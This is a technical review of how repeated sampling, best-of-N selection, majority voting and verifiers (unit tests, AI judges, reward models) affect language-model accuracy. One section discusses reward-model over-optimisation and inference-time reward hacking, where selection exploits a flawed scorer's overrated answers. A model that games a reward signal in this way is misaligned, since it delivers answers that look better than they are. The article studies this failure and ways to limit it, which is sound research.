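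|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 95% |
| 4 | 25% | 86% |
| 32 | 3% | 37% |
| 365 | 0.3% | 5% |

As the possible answers multiply, a verifier's acceptance becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right, even though each check takes as long as before and the verifier makes mistakes at the same rates. Verification gets harder in the sense that the user needs a verifier with a lower false-positive rate to get the same reliability.

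An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 18 here. At p = 0.05, it raises the odds from 1:19 to 18:19, just under even. At p = 0.005, it raises them from 1:199 to only 18:199. To restore the 49% ceiling, f would have to fall about tenfold, from 5% to about 0.5%, matching the tenfold fall in p.

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, find the same proportion in a mathematical model of AI systems that search for new knowledge by generating candidates, keeping those that pass a verifier and retraining on them. As the easy discoveries run out, new correct answers become rarer and the tolerable false-positive rate falls, which Avestimehr and colleagues call the contamination trap. By their formula, if t = 0.9 and at most one in five additions may be wrong, the false-positive rate can be as high as 1.2% when 5% of candidates are new and correct, but only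 0.11% when 0.5% are. Retraining on an error that gets through may also make the generator produce it more often.

Precision also limits how closely a weak model can match a strong one through repeated sampling. If the strong model's single answers are right more often than the weak model's accepted answers, no amount of sampling will make the weak model as reliable. On two sets of programming problems, Stroebl and colleagues found several models that could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, even with unlimited attempts.

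Iyengar's formula assumes that candidates for the same task are independent, meaning that the result for one does not change the odds for the next. Near-copies of an answer break this assumption, because a verifier that accepts one copy will probably accept the others.

The formula also applies to one task at a time, so using it with an average solve rate across tasks can overstate coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, solves competition problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. Iyengar calculates only 61% from the individual solve rates of 128 problems, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

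### When wrong answers have a cost

So far, a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. In practice it is often worse, for example when a program with a hidden bug reaches customers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and no answer scores 0. Submitting an answer that is right with probability q then gains q − c(1 − q) points on average, which is positive only if

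q > c / (1 + c)

The answer must be more than 50% likely to be right when c is 1, 80% when c is 4 and 89% when c is 8. If a verifier can't raise that likelihood above 49%, it falls short even when c is 1, so the best number of candidates is zero.

When some tasks are easy and others hard, the best number of candidates may be small instead. Suppose half the tasks have a solve rate of 0.5 and half have a solve rate of 0.005, with the same verifier and c = 4. An accepted answer is 95% likely to be right on an easy task and 8% likely on a hard one. The average score is +0.08 points with one candidate per task and −0.40 with ten, even though the share of tasks answered correctly rises from 23% to 49%. After the first few candidates, most of the easy tasks already have an accepted answer, so nearly every new acceptance comes from a hard task and is probably wrong.

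Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They sampled 200 programs per problem from each model, accepted the first program that passed the standard unit tests, and used a larger set of tests to decide whether it was correct. A correct program earned 1 point, and a wrong one lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. They repeated the process 1,000 times with the samples in random order and deducted no points for computing.

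The best number of attempts was often below ten. At a penalty of 4, it was at most five for all four models shown, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. If the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, and on the hard ones a passing program was more likely to be wrong. For the Code Llama models, false positives rose slowly with the number of attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. The researchers could not explain why the models differed.

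A pass that comes only after many failures is therefore suspect. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, asked human experts to recheck solutions to maths problems that an automatic verifier had accepted. For problems that needed two attempts to produce an accepted solution, the experts judged 28% of the accepted solutions wrong. The figure was 35% for problems that needed three or four attempts and 49% for those that needed five to eight. Two AI judges that rechecked the solutions found only about a quarter to a half as many errors. (These percentages are shares of *accepted* solutions, so they are not false-positive rates.)

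The pattern arises because few candidates pass on a hard problem, so the verifier's mistakes make up a larger share of those it accepts. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the candidates for a problem pass, about 5% of those accepted are wrong. If one in eight passes, 37% are wrong. If only one in twenty passes, the verifier's mistakes could account for all the accepted answers, and none of the candidates may be right.

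Solutions that pass only after many attempts can also make training data worse. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own solutions. The model averaged 20.7 across five maths benchmarks when the solutions came from 16 attempts per problem, and 21.7 when they came from two. The gap is small, but the longer search gave no benefit even though it produced three times as many training examples.

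### Choosing the candidate with the top score

Many systems use a reward model to score every candidate, then submit the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N. This can do much better than picking an accepted candidate at random, because it uses differences in score that a pass/fail check discards. But its success rate can also fall as the number of candidates grows.

Imagine a scorer that sorts 1,000 candidates for one question as follows.

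| Score | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| High | 250 | 50 | 83% |
| Low | 48 | 642 | 7% |

A single random candidate is right 30% of the time. Choosing the top-scoring candidate, with ties broken at random, gives a right answer 75% of the time from a pool of 10, but only 43% from a pool of 100 and 23% from a pool of 300. Accuracy falls because most of the candidates with the highest scores are wrong. This top group makes up only 10 in every 1,000 candidates, of which 8 are wrong and 2 are right. A pool of 10 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one of them, while a pool of 100 has a 63% chance. Whenever any are present, one of them is selected, so as the pool grows, accuracy approaches 20%, the share of the top group that is right.

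This scorer is good by most ordinary measures because it ranks most right answers above most wrong ones. But its mistakes are concentrated among the highest-scoring answers, which best-of-N tends to select. With 64 candidates, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) called this problem over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's preferences, used a proxy to choose the best of n answers, and then scored the chosen answer with the gold model. As n increased, the gold score first rose and then fell.

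They fitted the gold score with a simple curve,

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection shifts the answers from what the model normally writes. The constant α sets the initial gain and β sets the loss that eventually overtakes it, so the best result comes at d = α/(2β). Because d grows slowly, from 2.4 at n = 1,000 to 3.2 at n = 60,000, the decline may become visible only with a very large increase in candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies trained on more data reached higher gold scores. However, the experiment measured agreement with another model rather than correctness.

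Random errors in the scores are not enough to cause a decline. The highest-scoring answer in a large pool tends to have a score that is too high, but it may still be the best choice. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) showed that the effect of adding candidates depends on the kind of error. If errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every answer, more candidates keep helping, though by less and less. If large errors are somewhat more common than that, the success rate levels off above that of a random candidate but below 100%. If very large errors are much more common, an extremely high score eventually carries no information about quality, and the success rate falls back to that of a random candidate. If the scorer's errors vary most on bad answers, even normally distributed errors can push the success rate below that of a random candidate.

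Gui and colleagues then looked for declines in real data, testing 13 reward models on five tasks with 32 candidates per question. The highest-scoring eighth of candidates were right less often than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing code. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best with two candidates and lost 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three others did worse than a random choice from the start, losing between 7.6 and 17.1 points by 32. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists both patterns among four possible outcomes of stronger selection, along with steady improvement and an early loss followed by a gain.

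Best-of-N is therefore usually safe at 32 candidates, but success that is still rising at that point may fall as more are added. A developer with some labelled answers can use them to find the best N and stop there. In the six bad combinations, Gui and colleagues found that such a limit raised success by an average of 9.2 points on data they had not used to set it.

Another remedy is to rely less on the single highest score. Soft selection picks at random among candidates but favours those with high scores, so an overrated candidate isn't always chosen. Gui and colleagues found that it worked about as well as limiting the number of candidates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports that soft selection helped only modestly and that no single setting was best for every measure and type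 of error.

A third group of methods steers selection away from unusual answers, which a reward model has had less training to judge. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N with an imperfect reward model gets worse once N passes a threshold. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its accuracy rose and then fell as N grew. Their own method limits how far selection can stray from the model's usual answers, and its accuracy levelled off without falling. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that such limits also exclude good answers that are slightly unusual, and presents a different cautious rule whose results kept improving as N grew. But *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that plain best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal if the aim is to beat a rival's answer as often as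 possible.

Verifiers can also do harm earlier, when a system uses them to discard unpromising solutions halfway through. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested this with two older models of 7 billion parameters. On GSM8K, search guided by one kind of verifier beat unguided sampling by more than 20 points when each method produced one finished solution. With 32 solutions, the guided method's coverage was about 5 points lower than that of unguided sampling, and on the harder MATH problems it was nearly 30 points lower. The verifier had discarded every partial solution that could have led to the right answer. With another kind of verifier, 77% to 89% of failed searches had the same cause, depending on the model and problems.

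### Majority voting and the answer space

Majority voting needs no verifier. The software samples many candidates, groups those with identical final answers and submits the most common answer, even if it has less than half of the votes.

Voting among a model's answers can be more reliable when there are more possible answers. If a model answers a true/false question correctly 30% of the time, the wrong answer gets the other 70% and wins almost every large vote. If the errors are spread over 70 different answers with 1% each, the right answer wins easily. Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are many possible answers, because two blind guesses match half the time on a true/false question but only one time in 365 on a birthday.

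Choosing the most common answer works only if the wrong answers differ from one another. If 40% of a model's candidates share one mistake and 30% are right, the mistake wins, and sampling more candidates only makes that outcome more certain. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts to count the single D in DEEPSEEK, so no vote among those answers could have produced the right one.

When answers have no fixed form, voting may not work at all. Two correct programs or two good essays rarely match character for character, so every candidate may get only one vote. In their review of earlier work, Stroebl and colleagues describe voting as inefficient when a question has many possible answers and of limited use when answers do not fall into distinct groups.

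Even for short answers that are easy to compare, voting can fall far short of coverage. Iyengar analysed 10,000 candidates from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of the 128 MATH problems. Coverage reached 98%, meaning the model produced the right answer at least once on nearly every problem, but voting accuracy stayed near 43%. With that many votes, luck hardly affects the outcome. The model's most common answer was wrong on more than half of the problems.

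### How much coverage comes from guessing?

Producing the right answer once in 10,000 attempts does not show that a model can solve a problem. Many answers in the MATH benchmark are small whole numbers, so a long enough list of small numbers will contain most of them.

*Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) tested how well guessing alone would do on math problems. The researchers listed the most common answers in the MATH training set and offered the same list for each of 128 problems, without reading the questions. With 1,000 guesses, the list contained the right answer to 73% of the problems. It beat every model in the Pythia family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Earlier work had found that Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt and 57% in 10,000. The list's success suggests that much of this improvement came from guessing rather than a hidden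 ability.

The reasoning behind the right answers supports that interpretation. The researchers inspected ten solutions by Pythia-12B that ended in the correct number, and the reasoning was wrong in nine of them. In one of the nine, about two cyclists riding towards each other, the model made up a distance, wrongly concluded from 10 = 4x that x = 5, and so arrived at the correct answer of 5 miles.

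Stronger models did beat the list. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97% with 1,000 samples. But ten samples from the model followed by 990 guesses from the list reached 91%, so most of the model's advantage came from the first few attempts. On a set of factual questions, the list overtook the models given enough attempts, partly because models often repeat answers and the list never does.

The list of 1,000 guesses relies on a small set of possible answers, so it would not help with writing a program. It also provides only coverage, because a user would still need an almost perfect verifier to find the right guess. High coverage is therefore most impressive on tasks where guessing would almost never work, and a benchmark with short, common answers can make repeated sampling look more useful than it is.

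### Dividing a budget between sampling and checking

Each candidate and each check costs money, so developers have to decide how many of each to buy and, when many tasks share one budget, how long to persist with each task. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) prove in *More Bang for the Buck* that the best policy for solving as many tasks as possible is to try every unsolved task once before trying any of them again. Each failure is evidence that a task is hard, so the next attempt is better used on a task with fewer failed attempts. In their illustration, a system that keeps trying each problem until it solves it gets stuck on the third of eight problems and uses up the rest of its 120 attempts there. The result also holds for imperfect verifiers, provided that the share of right answers they reject and the share of wrong answers they accept add up to less than 1.

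Iyengar asks how to split the budget for each task among models, candidates and checks. The proposed method, SPLIT, starts with a pilot in which a developer collects a few dozen candidates for each sample task and records which are right and which the verifier accepts. SPLIT uses these records to estimate how difficulty and verifier errors vary across tasks. It then applies the success formula, or a similar one for top scores, to every plan within the budget and recommends the one with the highest predicted success.

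Iyengar tested SPLIT on public data from benchmarks in maths, science and programming, using half the tasks for the pilot and the other half to judge the plan. On average, its plans came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Each fixed rule did much worse in at least one setting.

| Fixed rule | Setting where it did badly | Points below the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the strongest model | MATH | 12.4 |
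| Split samples equally between models | MATH | 16.7 |
| Check each candidate once | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.6 |
| Check each candidate nine times | GPQA | 3.8 |
| Always use the same acceptance threshold | SWE-bench Verified | 2.6 |

The strongest model did worse on MATH because a single sample from it used about eight times as much of the budget as one from the small model. With a budget of four units, the rule could not draw any samples, so it submitted nothing. SPLIT drew three samples from the small model and solved 36% of the problems. At large budgets, the strongest model was close to the best choice.

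Using several models also helps less than expected, because they tend to fail on the same problems. Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with another small model, Gemma-7B, added 1.6 points on MATH, but would have added 5 if the two had failed independently.

Repeated checks have a similar weakness. Taking the majority verdict of several AI judges raises precision only if it increases the acceptance of right answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. On 500 MATH problems, using a majority of nine judges instead of one increased the acceptance of right answers by 2.6% and of wrong answers by 5.2%, because many wrong answers got past most of the judges. The extra checks changed success by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and success rose by 4.8 points with 64 candidates. But each check used as much of the budget as a candidate in this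 test, so always running nine was still a poor use of it.

The best selection rule also depends on the task. Submitting the candidate with the highest combined score from many verifiers gave 86% to 93% on the MATH problems, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, the same method gave about 43%, worse than a single judge's verdict.

Checking can even lower the success rate when there is only one candidate. Iyengar examined a coding agent that repairs faults in real software, together with an AI verifier that estimates whether each repair is correct. Without the verifier, one attempt fixed 32.5% of the faults. When the system discarded repairs that the verifier rated below 50%, success fell to 25.1%. With a single attempt, the success formula reduces to tp, so a verifier cannot raise success and lowers it whenever it rejects a correct repair. Here it rejected about 23% of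 the correct repairs, with no second attempt to replace them. SPLIT therefore used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

In these scores, a missing repair counts the same as a faulty one. A company that loses more from a faulty repair than from a missing one might still want the filter. Stroebl and colleagues sometimes found it best to make no attempt for the same reason.

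SPLIT also needs a pilot with known answers, run on the models the developer will use. In a test with 175 coding systems, small pilots of the oldest systems led to forecasts that were far too low for the newer ones. Verifier errors also change with the generator, so a developer who switches to a better model has to measure them again.

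## How accurate are tests, reward models and AI judges?

The error rates of unit tests, AI judges and reward models depend on which model generates the answers, because better models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are harder to catch. The models in most of these studies date from 2023 to 2025, so the rates may differ for current models.

### Unit tests

Unit tests miss faults that appear only on inputs they do not cover. HumanEval, the set of short programming problems, has a limited number of tests per problem, and a later version, HumanEval+, adds many more. Iyengar compared 17 models, using the original tests as the verifier and the larger set of tests as the truth. The false-positive rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model from 2023, to 31% for GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. More capable models tended to have higher false-positive rates, with a rank correlation of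 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). On MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks, the correlation across ten models was 0.95.

Stroebl and colleagues found what looks like the opposite on the same benchmarks. Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when a weaker model had written them. Both findings can be true because Iyengar's figure is the share of *wrong* programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues looked at the share of *passing* programs that are wrong. The table shows how the two shares can move in opposite directions. In it, each model writes 1,000 programs, and every correct program passes.

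| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs | 200 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 800 | 100 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 40 | 31 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 31% |
| Precision | 200 of 240, or 83% | 900 of 931, or 97% |

The tests miss a much larger share of the strong model's mistakes than of the weaker model's, but the strong model makes so few mistakes that its passing programs are still more likely to be right. Someone deciding whether to use a program that has passed needs the precision (the share of passing programs that are right), while judging whether the tests are good enough requires the false-positive rate (the share of wrong programs that pass).

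An average rate also hides large differences between problems. Stroebl and colleagues found that a minority of problems with poor tests accounted for much of the effect. Iyengar found a similar pattern in CodeContests, a collection of competition problems. Most problems had no wrong programs that passed the public tests, but a few had many.

Better tests need unusual inputs, which random testing rarely produces. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding up the distances from every point in a tree-shaped network to its root. A simple program walks each path separately, which is fast enough on a random tree because the paths are short. The program is too slow if the tree is a single long chain, but a random generator will almost never produce one.

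He and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o create inputs in several ways. It wrote ten small inputs modelled on the examples in the problem. It also wrote programs that produce random inputs within the permitted range, or inputs for each possible answer if the problem has only a few, such as yes and no. Finally, it described flawed solutions a programmer might try, then wrote programs to produce inputs that would make them fail. The expected outputs came from up to eight correct solutions written by people, and the researchers kept a test only if two of these solutions gave the same output. This cost about $0.23 per problem.

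The resulting tests, called HardTests, cover 26,600 competition problems. He and colleagues compared them with TACO, an older set. The table gives the precision of each set, which is the share of passing programs that were correct.

| Who wrote the programs | Hardest problems, TACO | Hardest problems, HardTests | Average, TACO | Average, HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (2024) | 18% | 56% | 61% | 79% |
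| GPT-4o (2024) | 63% | 82% | 88% | 93% |
| Human programmers | 62% | 64% | 81% | 79% |

HardTests also rejected fewer correct programs, raising the true-positive rate for GPT-4o's programs from 75% to 96%. But precision on programs written by people did not improve overall. The HardTests paper attributes this to differences in the kinds of mistakes. The new tests are especially good at catching slow programs, and 30% of the models' wrong programs failed by being too slow, compared with 15% of the human ones.

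Better tests also make better training data. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small 2025 model, on the same problems with each set of tests. On 105 new problems, the model's chance of solving a problem within ten attempts rose from 56% to 65% with HardTests and to 57% with TACO. Its first-attempt success rate barely changed with either set.

This method needs correct solutions to compute the expected outputs. Someone who asks a chatbot for a new program has none, so the model must write the tests without them. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) found that every model it evaluated struggled to expose the harder faults and that the best models fell well short of human experts. GPT-4.1 scored 42 on programs that give wrong outputs but only 21 on programs that run too slowly.

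### AI judges

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Each answered every problem 64 times, and each judge saw eight of those answers, half of them correct where possible.

The generator's ability mainly affected how many wrong answers the judges caught. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B (a false-positive rate of 32%) but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B (a rate of 83%). Zhou and colleagues made this comparison only on problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the gap isn't explained by strong models failing only on the hardest problems. The examples they inspected suggest that a weak model's wrong solution often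 contradicts itself, whereas a strong model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

Problem difficulty mainly affected how many right answers the judges accepted. Judges sometimes solved the problem themselves and compared the results. A judge that gets a hard problem wrong may reject a right answer because it differs from its own.

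Models that were better at solving problems were usually better judges. On medium-difficulty problems, judging accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own solving ability, but on hard maths problems it levelled off at about 65%, where chance is 50%. When the generator was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, using GPT-4o as the judge improved results little more than using the small Qwen2.5-7B. A bigger judge therefore helps most with medium-difficulty problems and weaker generators.

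Judges catch more of a weak model's mistakes than a strong model's, so filtering can bring the weak model close to the strong one. On a group of fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points ahead of Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the lead was 2.5 points.

One AI judge's approval can be weak evidence that an answer is right. Iyengar analyzed real verdicts from eight AI judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model, to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. Its acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 1.8, compared with 18 for the verifier in the earlier worked example.

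Models trained to reason at length before answering are better judges. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, tested judges on difficult cases left over from their experiments with Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o marked 31% of the wrong answers as wrong, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked 22.5%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from September 2024, marked 69% as wrong and accepted every right answer. Shown a right and a wrong answer together, GPT-4o picked the right one 43% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, and o1-preview picked it 85% of the time. Zhao and colleagues chose hard cases, so these judges should catch more mistakes in ordinary answers.

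### When a majority of judges helps

Asking several judges helps if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's MATH-500 data, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had accepted 51% of wrong answers independently of the others, that share would have been only about 15%.

A majority vote exaggerates whichever verdict most judges would give. If 25% of judges would accept a wrong answer, a majority of nine accepts it only 5% of the time, but if 75% would accept it, a majority accepts it 95% of the time. Voting also exaggerates the verdicts on right answers, so, as in the earlier comparison of one judge with nine, precision rises only if voting multiplies the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones.

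Iyengar illustrates this with a problem that the generator solves 40% of the time. For 60% of the wrong answers, three-quarters of verifier calls accept the answer, and for the rest, almost none do. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60%. The effect on precision also depends on how voting changes the share of right answers accepted.

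| How judges treat right answers | | One call | Very large majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always accept 90% and never accept 10% | True-positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| | Precision | 56% | 50% |
| Each call has a 60% chance of accepting any of them | True-positive rate | 60% | 100% |
| | Precision | 46% | 53% |

In the upper half of the table, adding votes increases the number of wrong answers accepted but not the number of right ones. In the lower half, voting increases both, and the gain in right answers is large enough to raise precision.

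On MATH-500, taking the majority vote of nine real judges lowered precision on 61% of the problems, though average precision hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, more of the wrong answers fooled only a minority of judges. Voting raised precision on 86% of those questions, and average precision rose from 57% to 64%.

Developers need error rates for individual questions to predict such gains well. A forecast that applied average error rates to every question predicted that nine judge calls would add 10 points on GPQA. This was about twice the real gain, because the forecast did not account for how the judges' accuracy changed with question difficulty. Iyengar found the same problem with an AI verifier of software repairs, which was more lenient on easy faults than on hard ones.

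### Models that check their own answers

A model that judges its own answers is especially likely to repeat the mistakes it made in producing them. Early papers on self-criticism nevertheless reported large improvements. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) tested self-criticism on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The model proposed a solution, criticised it and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In a second set-up, an ordinary program checked each solution exactly and told GPT-4 only whether it was right. In a third, GPT-4 got no feedback and answered the same question up to 25 times, until the program accepted an answer.

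| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Exact checker with feedback | Exact checker, 25 fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers | 5% | 3% | 36% | 42% |
| Colour a network so that linked points differ | 16% | 2% | 38% | 44% |
| Plan how to stack blocks | 40% | 55% | 60% | 72% |
| Stack blocks, with the words disguised | 4% | 0% | 10% | 14% |

Self-checking made results worse on three of the four tasks. On the colouring task, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid solutions and then often replaced them with worse ones. Most of the improvement with the exact checker came from making more guesses and reliably recognising a right one. Pointing out specific errors helped a great deal only on the ordinary block-stacking task, where it raised success from 60% to 87%.

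Models newer than GPT-4 have also gained little from checking themselves. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 open models on nine tasks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They measured a verifier's gain as its precision minus the generator's solve rate. If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 70% of the answers the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 10 points. On average, models gained least from checking themselves, somewhat more from a verifier in the same model family and most from a verifier in a different family.

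Stronger models had higher false-positive rates on their own answers. Lu and colleagues also found that judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solution text resembled their own. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that judges favour familiar reasoning.

Another reason for the small gain is that newer models already check themselves while solving, which leaves fewer mistakes to find in a separate check afterwards. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models, 73% of those from DeepSeek models, and only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Reasoning training made the Qwen models better at judging other families' answers but reduced how much they gained from judging their own.

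Judges also helped more on Sudoku, logic puzzles and maths than on questions of fact. A judge can check a Sudoku grid against the rules, but checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as answering the question.

These results favour using a judge from a different model family than the generator, though the two may still make the same mistakes. This means choosing a judge for each generator, since the judge that works best for one may work poorly for another.

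### Reward models

To use a reward model to accept or reject answers, a developer has to set a score threshold. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored answers to MATH-500 problems from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted a larger share of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker model's.

The cause was a shift in the scores as a whole. Suppose a reward model gives a weak generator's right answers about 70 and its wrong answers about 40, and scores a stronger generator's answers 10 points higher in both cases. A threshold of 55 is midway between the weak generator's typical right and wrong answers, but only 5 points above the stronger generator's typical wrong answer. Raising the threshold to 65 restores the original balance between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones.

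When Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each generator's right answers passed, the effect disappeared. Only 9 of the 19 reward models still passed more of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker model's, about as many as expected by chance. Resetting the threshold requires some answers from the new generator that people have already marked right or wrong. Unit tests have no threshold to raise, so the only remedy is better tests.

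Choosing the reward model is harder, because one that ranks high on a leaderboard may not do well on a new task. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, generated 100 answers per question with Llama 3.3 70B, released in late 2024. On MATH-500, the first answer was correct for 78.0% of questions. Letting the top reward model on a popular leaderboard choose the answer gave 78.2%, and choosing by the average score of the ten top-ranked reward models gave 75.4%.

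### Combining weak verifiers

A plain average gives a poor verifier as much influence as a good one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a system called Weaver that weights 33 reward models and judges by their estimated accuracy. A developer with thousands of marked answers could measure each verifier's accuracy directly. Weaver instead estimates it mostly from how often the verifiers agree, and needs marked answers for only about 1% of the questions.

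It first converts every score into a yes or no vote and discards verifiers that seem uninformative. It then assumes that, once it is settled whether an answer is right, one verifier's mistakes say nothing about another's. Under this assumption, two accurate verifiers agree often because both follow the truth, while two that guess agree only by chance. For verifiers i and j, with a share p of answers being right, the chance that both vote yes is

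P(both yes) = p × tᵢ × tⱼ + (1 − p) × fᵢ × fⱼ

where t and f are each verifier's true-positive and false-positive rates. The left side can be counted without knowing which answers are right, and the marked questions supply p. With many verifiers there are many such equations, and Weaver finds the error rates that fit them best. It uses those rates to calculate the probability that each candidate is right and submits the most probable one.

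| Method, with Llama 3.3 70B | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 83.0% | 47.4% |
| Weaver, 100 answers | 93.4% | 72.1% |
| At least one of 100 answers right | 98.6% | 81.0% |

Weaver came close to o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, which scored 94.4% and 74.0% with a single answer. But the assumption that verifiers make mistakes independently is doubtful, since many wrong answers got past most of Iyengar's judges. If several verifiers make the same mistake, the method can treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

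In Iyengar's later reanalysis, Weaver's combined score did worse than a single judge on GPQA, at about 43%. This isn't directly comparable with Weaver's original GPQA result, because Iyengar used answers from the older Llama 3.1 70B and 646 questions rather than the smaller GPQA Diamond set. The reanalysis shows that a developer can't count on the same gain with another generator and another set of questions, but it doesn't refute the original result.

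Running more than 30 verifiers on every candidate also takes a lot of computing. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined score. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computing needed for verification by up to 99.97%.

### Comparing candidates to find errors

Language models often miss a mistake when they read a solution from start to finish, but do better when told where to look. Comparing two candidate solutions that disagree shows where to look, because at least one must be wrong at the point where they diverge.

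Zhao and colleagues used this in a system where Gemini 1.5 Pro both wrote and checked the answers. The model produced 200 solutions per problem and checked the promising ones 50 times each. Before each check, it rewrote the solution as a formal-looking proof, which made errors easier to spot. If the best candidates had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs, found where they diverged and decided which was right at that point.

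| Problems solved | Most common answer | Checking only | Checking and comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500) | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| AIME 2024, second exam (15) | 4 | 7 | 8 |

On MATH, checking did slightly worse than a simple vote without comparison and slightly better with it. The figures come from single runs, so differences of a few problems could be luck. On one AIME problem, 124 of 200 solutions gave the wrong answer 1, and only one gave the right answer, 601. Careful checking gave the solutions with the answer 1 scores of at most 36%, and the one with 601 a score of 98%.

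A larger pool of candidates also made verification more accurate in these experiments, even though the verifier had more wrong answers to reject. Zhao and colleagues measured this only on questions that had at least one right candidate and that voting had not already solved. They explain that a larger pool is more likely to include a right solution that is also clearly written, and clear solutions are easier to recognise as right.

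These results show that a model can benefit from checking its own answers if it does far more than give a single yes-or-no verdict. The full procedure would have cost about $650 per AIME question at the prices of the time. Discarding weak candidates early would have cut that to about $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker would have reduced it to $12. With Flash as the checker, the procedure solved seven of the 15 AIME problems, one fewer than with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

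### Checking one step at a time

A step-level verifier scores a solution while the generator is still writing it, so the system can drop a bad start early and use its computing power on better ones. But a long solution gives the verifier many chances to make a mistake. If it rejects 2% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, a correct 50-step solution has only a 36% chance (0.98^50) of being kept. Yu, Li and Wang's guided searches often failed this way, by discarding every partial solution that could have succeeded.

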